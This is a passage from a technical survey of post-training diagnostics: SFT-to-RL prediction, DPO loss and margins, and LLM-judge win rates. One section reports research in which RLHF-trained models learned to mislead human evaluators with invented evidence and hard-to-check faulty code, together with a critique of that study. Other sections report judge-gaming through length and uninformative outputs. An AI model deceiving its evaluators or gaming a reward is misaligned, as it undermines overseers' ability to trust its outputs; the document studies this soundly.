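Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether SFT scores on mathematics predict scores after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, varying how many solutions they used, how they selected them and how many passes they made through them. They then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned models with GRPO, repeating it at least four times for each recipe and keeping the best result. They measured pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over seven benchmarks. In total, they trained hundreds of models and used more than a million GPU hours.

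In several cases, the model with the higher SFT score ended up worse after GRPO. Mistral scored higher after eight SFT passes through the same solutions than after two, but scored lower after GRPO. Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but the models trained on the shortest solutions gained much less from GRPO and had lower final scores. Repeated passes raised Qwen3's SFT score far above the untuned model's score, but its final score went down.

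These cases are exceptions to a fairly strong trend. The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's rho) between pass@1 after GRPO and three diagnostics measured before it.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of solutions and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of solutions | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
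| Selection of solutions | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the model's loss on solutions it has not trained on, taken from the same collection as its training data. As the model made repeated passes over the training data, its test score kept improving but its held-out loss eventually rose sharply, a sign that it was memorising. Models with a high held-out loss then gained less from GRPO. Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different selections of solutions, because a model trained on short solutions will predict other short solutions well whatever its ability.

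The last column is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and Kang and colleagues used $n = 256$. An invented example shows why it can predict the outcome better than pass@1. Model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. Model B solves every problem 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@64 practically 100%. With groups of eight, model A never gives GRPO the mix of right and wrong answers it needs, while 98% of model B's groups contain one. Model A has the better SFT score, but GRPO can't improve it.

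A high rank correlation did not always mean an accurate forecast. Kang and colleagues fitted a line on half of the Mistral models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half. Where the number of solutions and passes varied, pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation in those scores, compared with 79% for held-out loss. The table also leaves out Qwen3, whose final scores were too close together to rank, and every row covers one base model, one subject and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

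### Other changes to the fine-tuning stage

Models trained with different SFT loss functions can also change rank after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-1.7B, the model that scored best after SFT was trained with a loss that skips every token the model finds improbable. After reinforcement learning, it scored worst, below the model trained with ordinary SFT. Ranking the SFT models by success over many attempts did not always match their final order either. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT, a variant of SFT, produced a stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT, but that checkpoint gained less from reinforcement learning.

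Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. In SFT the model learns from solutions that another model wrote, but in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. If it would almost never continue a solution the way the other model did, what it learned about the later steps is of little use. Their remedy gives a token less weight when the model is less likely to continue as the example does. On the logic puzzles this raised the final pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B from 13.1% to 38.3%, a large effect for a change that could easily fail to show up in an SFT score.

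Aphale and Liu (2026) varied only the length of SFT in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes, applied GRPO to each version and repeated everything with three random seeds. The last two columns come from separate evaluations, with 20 and 128 responses per problem respectively.

| Passes in SFT | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO |
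|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version with the best pass@1 before GRPO did worst after GRPO in both evaluations. Aphale and Liu emphasise the peak results, where the gap between the shortest and longest SFT is 32 points. In the evaluation with more responses, the gap is only 4 points, and all five versions had a lower pass@10 than before GRPO. The reversal looks real but much smaller than in the peak results, though both evaluations use the same 40 problems.

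Success over many attempts did not predict the final results here. Before GRPO, pass@64 differed by only 3.5 points across the five versions, and the version with the highest pass@10 had the lowest afterward. The strong correlations Kang and colleagues found for pass@64 may therefore depend on using models that differ more in which problems they can solve at all.

Aphale and Liu's explanation is that long SFT makes the model's answers too alike for GRPO to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all eight answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$, which reaches one half when $p$ falls to 8.3%. In one run, the success rate of the version with 5.8 passes fell to 2% by step 200, at which point about 85% of its groups would contain no correct answer. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained in the same way, started between 35% and 41% and never came near 8.3%. Its versions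 all finished within about four points of one another, so choosing by SFT score would have done little harm.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also shows over-training. It compared three checkpoints on MATH-500. The checkpoint with the most SFT had a training loss of 0.002 and the best pass@1, at 15.8%. A checkpoint with moderate SFT had a loss of 0.111 and a pass@1 of 15.2%, but with repeated attempts it solved 30.5% of the problems, compared with 27.0% for the over-trained checkpoint.

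In a more extreme test, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no correlation between a model's accuracy after deliberately corrupted SFT and its accuracy after GRPO (-0.06 to 0.00, however many attempts the models had). Every version with SFT still beat GRPO alone, so SFT was useful, perhaps because it taught the model the form of an answer, but accuracy at the end of SFT did not measure that benefit.

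### Three readings of one preference pair

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the reward margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response ($y_c$) minus that of the rejected one ($y_r$). Each implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with $\pi_\theta(y_c) > \pi_\theta(y_r)$, which doesn't involve the reference model.

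Take an invented pair and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | -60 | -50 |
| Log-probability after DPO | -64 | -58 |
| Change | -4 | -8 |

The margin has risen from 0 to $0.1 \times (-4 + 8) = 0.4$, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513. The pair counts as correct under reward accuracy. But the preferred response is now 55 times less likely than it was and still about 400 times less likely than the rejected one, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy.

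In their study of preference rankings, Chen and colleagues tested publicly available models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, and found that most had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, four tuned models scored 40% to 42%.

Length explains part of that. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses are less probable, and people often prefer the longer one. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%. This adjustment is fairer to long responses, but models do not generate text according to length-adjusted probabilities.

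Perfect training would not always produce perfect rankings either. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_c$, the ideal outcome of DPO, or of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi^*(y_r)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the invented pair, the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 units of log-probability. If 75% of raters prefer the other response, the last factor adds $10\log 3$, or 11.0 units, just enough to reverse the order. If only 70% do, it adds 8.5, and even the ideal policy ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues calculated this ceiling on ranking accuracy for AlpacaFarm at several values of $\beta$. The median ceiling was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and on whether they adjusted for length, so the tuned models fell 19 to 59 percentage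 points short of it.

### Why wrong rankings stay wrong

To see how the shortfall arises, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But when it reached its lowest value on held-out data, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs already ranked correctly.

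The loss function allows this because it has no term for the order itself. Let $c$ be the reference model's error on a pair, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)$. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the margin reaches $\beta c$, and so only when

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair has to fall to 0.31 if the error is 10, and to 0.007 if the error is 50. An error of 50 is plausible for responses hundreds of tokens long.

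DPO also pushes less on a pair as the margin grows. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. Its magnitude is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is 0, and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. For the pair with an error of 50, the derivative is almost zero by the time the ranking is about to change. Held-out loss usually starts rising well before then, and a careful team stops training when it does.

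A model that ranks two responses wrongly isn't necessarily bad, since it may never write either one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it tracks win rate only near the reference model, but they tested this on just one model, Pythia 2.8B, and one dataset, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. They measured distance from the reference model by how far the weights had moved. Loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to decline, so a team that waited for that loss to rise would have stopped training too late.

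Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had a stronger influence on the DPO loss. Ranking accuracy is therefore most useful for short or tightly restrained DPO runs. Using it to compare two DPO methods could easily favor the worse one if they change the model by very different amounts.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Many people who run DPO are surprised to see the probability of the preferred responses fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that after a common form of SFT this has to happen. For any policy, the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model is

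$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model is proportional to the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start and below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Many recipes first run SFT on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses are then typical samples from the reference model, so their average reward has to fall.

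Suppose a prompt has three good responses, which appear among the preferred ones 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and SFT has taught the reference model exactly these probabilities. If DPO changes them to 70%, 20% and 10%, the average log-ratio over the preferred responses is

$$0.5\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = -0.09$$

Any other change would also give a negative average. Without SFT, the reference model might have started at 20%, 30% and 50%, and a policy that moved from there to 50%, 30% and 20% would have an average of +0.27.

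In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell when SFT came first, while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the preferred responses kept a positive reward. Real SFT only approximates the distribution of preferred responses, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The formula holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, whether better or worse, so a falling reward after this kind of SFT does not by itself indicate damage. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which may be better or may be the kind of text a model produces when DPO overoptimises.

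*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) offers some evidence on when the fall does harm. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent that looks up and changes records in simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking systems. The training data was 161 pairs, each with a preferred action from the agent's own successful attempts and a rejected action from its failures. Tang tried 16 DPO configurations and describes three in detail.

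| Configuration | Reward of preferred actions | Margin | Accuracy | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for use | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| Longer training | -0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| Longer training, higher learning rate, lower β | -1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The last configuration has the best margin and accuracy, although it did severe damage. The sign of the preferred actions' reward identified the harmful runs, and unlike the margin, it does not depend on the value of $\beta$. Tang reports the same pattern across the other configurations, but the study used only one model, gives no error bars, and drew its training pairs and test from the same tasks.

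Tang's rule probably does not apply to the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues analysed. Tang did not first run SFT on the preferred actions, so their average reward did not have to fall below zero, and a negative value meant that the agent had become less likely to repeat its own successes. After SFT on the preferred responses, both good and bad runs should have a negative reward, so discarding runs for that reason would eliminate them all.

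A growing margin was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on long additions and subtractions. Correct solutions were paired with incorrect ones either at random or by the model's own judgement of their quality. The margin kept growing in both runs, but with random pairs accuracy stopped improving halfway through training and ended at 29.6%. With judged pairs, accuracy improved for longer and reached 34.9%.

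Hiss and colleagues used pairs of correct GSM8K solutions that differed only in quality. They measured quality in three ways and ran DPO once for each.

| How the pairs were ranked | Reward margin | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's certainty about each token | Highest | 71.2% |
| By a larger model | Grew more slowly | 75.5% |
| By the model itself | Near zero | 69.3% |

The untrained model scored 67.8%. The run with the near-zero margin was the weakest of the three, but the run with the highest margin was not the best. The model can easily distinguish solutions it is certain about from the others, which presumably makes the margin easy to widen. A margin depends on how easy the pairs are to separate as well as on how much the model has learned from them, so margins aren't comparable between runs with different pairs.

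### Lower loss, fewer wins

DPO losses are also hard to compare when the preference pairs differ. *What Is Missing* (2026) tests a new way for a judge to rate responses against ordinary numerical ratings, and cites a lower DPO training loss as evidence for the new method. The loss fell by 0.0059 with the new ratings and by 0.0020 with the numerical ones. But the two methods produce different preference pairs, so the two losses are averages over different data. Both drops are also less than 1% of DPO's starting loss of 0.693.

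Even on identical pairs, the model with the lower loss can be worse. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that DPO lacks what they call win rate-correspondence, meaning that improving the training objective does not always improve the win rate. One cause is that the loss covers only the responses in the dataset, which also lets DPO overoptimise. In an invented example, a prompt has a good, a fair and a terrible response, every rater agrees on that order, the dataset contains only the pair of good and fair, and $\beta = 1$.

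| | Good | Fair | Terrible | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Policy 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.47 | 54% |
| Policy 2 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.22 | 26% |

Policy 2 has by far the lowest loss because it lowered the probability of the fair response more sharply than that of the good one. It gives the terrible response three quarters of the time, but the loss doesn't measure this.

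Using fresh responses from the policy would expose the terrible response but not fully fix the diagnostic, because DPO loss is lowest when the policy matches the raters' degree of preference, while win rate is highest when the policy always gives the more popular response. Suppose there are only two responses, 60% of raters prefer the first, and the reference model gives each half of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives the first response 60% of the time has a loss of 0.67 on pairs of different responses and a win rate of 51%. Giving it 90% of the time raises the loss to 0.98 and the win rate to 54%.

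The DPO loss is meant to balance win rate against closeness to the reference model, so a defender of DPO could point out that the 60% policy is closer. However, Zhang and Ranganath constructed a case in which the loss improves but neither win rate nor closeness does. Their argument shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in practice. It fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who saw win rate decline while the loss was still falling. Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

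Loss is more informative when the training objective is a form of win rate. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO on two datasets, using 36 versions of such an objective on each. Lower training loss went with a higher win rate on test prompts, even though the versions measure loss on different scales. They report only a p-value for this relation, 0.00008. With 72 results, that corresponds to a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.45. This is enough to show that failed optimisation is a common cause of poor results, but too weak for choosing between two runs with similar losses.

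## Does a win rate hold when the judge or the opponents change?

Many of the experiments described so far used win rate as the target. Alignment papers also use it as a training diagnostic, and the target is then the quality that a higher win rate is supposed to indicate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) points to papers that claim better instruction following, less harm and better reasoning but report little besides win rates. Win rates support those claims only if the model that wins more often still does so with a different judge or different opponents, and if its answers are also more often correct or safe.

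### How a benchmark produces a win rate

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that many alignment papers report, has 805 fixed prompts. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, the tested model $m$ and a baseline model $b$, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every prompt. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out. It then gives the probability $J$ that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average over the $N$ prompts:

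$$W(m) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i,\,y_{m,i},\,y_{b,i}\big)$$

A win rate depends on the prompts $x$, the baseline's answers $y_b$ and the judge $J$ as well as on the model. It also depends on how ties are counted. A model with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win and 67% if ties are dropped. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a full success, which would give 80%.

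Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the same prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent each time. The win rates include a correction for length.

| Model | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Claude 3 Opus | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.5% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 45.5% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 34.3% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |

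All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Mistral Large even ranked itself below Claude. But the win rates changed with the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a slightly higher win rate with Mistral as judge than Mistral Large had with Claude as judge, so someone comparing win rates from two papers that used different judges could pick the weaker model.

A change of opponent also moves the level, and it can change the order. The Bradley-Terry model, which many rankings use, gives each model a strength $\pi$ and assumes that

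$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

If a model's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths, a model of strength 1 wins 50% of its comparisons against an opponent of strength 1 and 25% against one of strength 3. Under this rule, models rank in the same order whichever opponent is used as the baseline. Real preferences between texts may not follow it. For example, judges might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60% of comparisons. With C as the baseline, B then scores 60% and A scores 40%, although A beats B directly.

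Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, while keeping the judge the same. The choice of baseline and the instructions to the judge had the largest effects on the scores. Replacing the prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums hardly changed the ranking.

### Longer answers

Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A model whose answer is longer in 90% of pairs then wins

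$$0.9\times 0.7 + 0.1\times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of its comparisons with no gain in quality. A judge that ignores length would give it 50%, and one that picks the longer answer only 40% of the time would give it 42%. If a new training method makes answers longer, its apparent success can therefore depend entirely on the judge's taste.

To remove this effect, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

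$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term represents the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second term, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for how easy or hard each prompt is for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the second term set to zero. If two models are equally good, $\phi = 1.11$ and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.85 and the model with the longer answer has a predicted win rate of 70%, compared with 50% without that term.

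The correction greatly changed the leaderboard. An open model that used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long. After the correction, the open model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is plausible but not firmly established (p = 0.07).

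Dubois and colleagues also told models to be concise or detailed. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction helped much less for the June 2023 GPT-4, whose raw win rate ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% (13.8 points) and corrected win rate from 21.6% to 33.8% (12.2 points). Some of that remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a detailed answer can be better. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for answers of different lengths.

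Correcting for length can also create a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where a full answer was good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A restriction on $\phi$ brought it down to 12.2%. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that even uninformative outputs could score highly.

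These are weaknesses of judges from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Newer judges may be harder to fool, but Lai and colleagues found in 2026 that judges often reached correct verdicts for unsound reasons, which suggests that the problem persists.

### Preferred and correct

Feuer and colleagues compared win rates with 19 benchmarks that have known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows the effect of DPO on three Llama 3 8B models already trained with SFT on different datasets. The first three result columns are average accuracies, and the last is the win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto.

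| SFT data | Stage | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu | SFT + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | SFT + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | SFT + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

DPO raised the win rate and lowered knowledge in all three cases. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety improved each time, so within each pair the model with the higher win rate was also safer. Between datasets the relation reverses. The Magpie model with DPO has by far the highest win rate, but the Tülu model without DPO, which has the lowest, beats it on knowledge, instruction following and safety. Across the six models, the rank correlation of win rate is -0.60 with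 knowledge, -0.77 with instruction following and -0.31 with safety. Win rate would have been a poor basis for choosing SFT data here on all three measures, but six related models can't establish a negative relation in general.

Feuer and colleagues tested what the judge responds to by altering answers from the DPO-trained Magpie model. Adding one important factual error to every answer lowered the score by 13%, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A score of 40 would therefore fall to about 35 with the errors and below 2 with the sarcasm. The comparison is a little unfair because the sarcastic version changed the whole answer, while the wrong version changed a single fact. The judge was also a small model, GPT-4o mini.

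They also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other criteria separately. The correlation with the overall verdict was almost 1 for style and about 0.9 for correctness. They conclude that judges put style first, but a judge that forms one overall impression and rates every criterion to match would produce similar numbers, so the altered answers are better evidence of what judges put first.

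Tests with known answers leave out much of what makes a response good, such as clarity and tone, so a model can improve in those respects while its knowledge score stays flat. This is a fair reason to use win rate as a measure of preference, but it does not justify citing a win rate in an abstract as proof of accuracy or safety.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Replacing the automatic judge with people doesn't guarantee that the ratings track correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. For the story questions, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one trained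 on people's evaluations of such arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate the quick checks that people make.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after PPO, without telling them which was which. Each task had 250 questions, and the readers had three minutes per question while the students had ten minutes per program. In all three settings, the judges approved a larger share of outputs after PPO, but the share that was correct barely changed.

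| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After PPO, the story model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs after PPO than before, so they were not trying less hard.

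Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model saw no story at all. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by learning to sound right. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer Llama model and a step of written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

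This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. The result about approval as a diagnostic holds up better, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its original evaluators did have the full story. These evaluators compared two policies of about equal accuracy and clearly favoured one. But they had only three minutes, too little time to read carefully when the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. People with more time would probably have made fewer errors, but many human evaluations are just as hurried.

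### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's votes into a score for each chatbot. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of direct comparisons, and 17 points about 52%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before releasing one. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

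Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the model versions are equally good. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, then on average the highest of two scores is too high by about 6 points, the highest of ten by 15, and the highest of 27 by 20. To show the noise, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, each better on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

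Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the intervals around 1052 and 1069 overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, and it is why publishing only the higher score would be misleading. Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive for the released model. The estimate is reasonable, because with 3,000 votes a score has a typical error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would then be about 14 points too high.

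Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread between versions. The size of the gain does depend on that spread. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer of 27 versions would then score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points would be real and would remain with new votes, and the other 9 would be luck.

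Arena regards the real part as a benefit, because the site has helped a developer find its best model. But those 36 points measure success with Arena's users and prompts, and a competitor that submits only one version gets none of them. Arena says that any developer may test several versions and that its policy has been public since March 2024, but Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Willison wrote on his blog in April 2025 that Arena's first reply missed the main point, which is that developers can still pick a winner and leave the other scores unpublished. Arena has since planned to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes would correct for luck, but the developer would keep the advantage of choosing among many versions.

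Developers can also train on the prompts they collect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment shows that training on similar prompts can double a win rate while the score on a knowledge test stays flat. Arena points out that it used fixed prompts and no human votes, so it doesn't show that a model's score on the live site would double. Training on past prompts could still help somewhat there, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

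The opponents and prompts on the site change as well. The share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving comparisons. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second, so its overall win rate would be 76% if the first kind made up 80% of prompts, and 34% if it made up 20%. Retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of prompts shifted, changed the final ranking of all four. The ranking still counted the old results, which came from a different mix of prompts. The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how much it has distorted the real leaderboard.

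### Where judges and people agree

A judge doesn't have to be right every time to rank models well. If it disagrees with people on 19% of pairs at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes

$$0.81\times 0.60 + 0.19\times 0.40 = 56\%$$

Judging errors that favour neither model shrink the difference in win rates but don't reverse the order. The worse model can win only if the errors favour its kind of answer, for example because the judge prefers longer answers. Comparing two runs of the same training recipe is therefore safer than comparing methods whose models write in different styles.

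The high correlations between automatic judges and human votes also come mostly from comparisons of very different models. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.986 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, while Feuer and colleagues found 0.81 among eight leading models. Noise and bias can more easily change the order within such a narrow group. For the same eight models, Arena-Hard had correlations of only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the true value behind the 0.51 could plausibly lie anywhere between -0.3 and 0.9.

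Janiak and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to compare responses with a reference answer on one criterion at a time, and checked its verdicts against those of three expert annotators. The judge and the annotators agreed on 98.4% of verdicts about safety, 84.8% about proactivity (whether a refusal offers helpful alternatives), 77.6% about factual accuracy and 63.2% about conciseness. Each verdict had two possible values, so two raters guessing evenly would agree half the time. High agreement on safety is also easy to reach if nearly all responses are safe, because two raters who each call a random 95% of responses safe would agree on about 90%. A check with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges also found close agreement on safety and more variation on conciseness. Janiak and colleagues therefore trust the broad trade-offs between methods more than the exact scores on subjective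 criteria.

They used this judge to compare training algorithms on prompts unlike the training data. DPO and KTO, a related method that needs only single responses marked good or bad, did best on factual accuracy. DPO and PPO were the safest. On one set of harmful requests, the DPO model complied with 13%, the PPO model with 18% and the KTO model with 31%. DPO also tended to write long answers, while PPO best balanced brevity and helpful refusals. A judge that gives one overall verdict has to weigh these criteria against each other, so two competent judges with different priorities could disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better. Reporting a separate win rate for each criterion would let readers see which results hold when the judge changes.

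## Does entropy mean the same across algorithms and base models?

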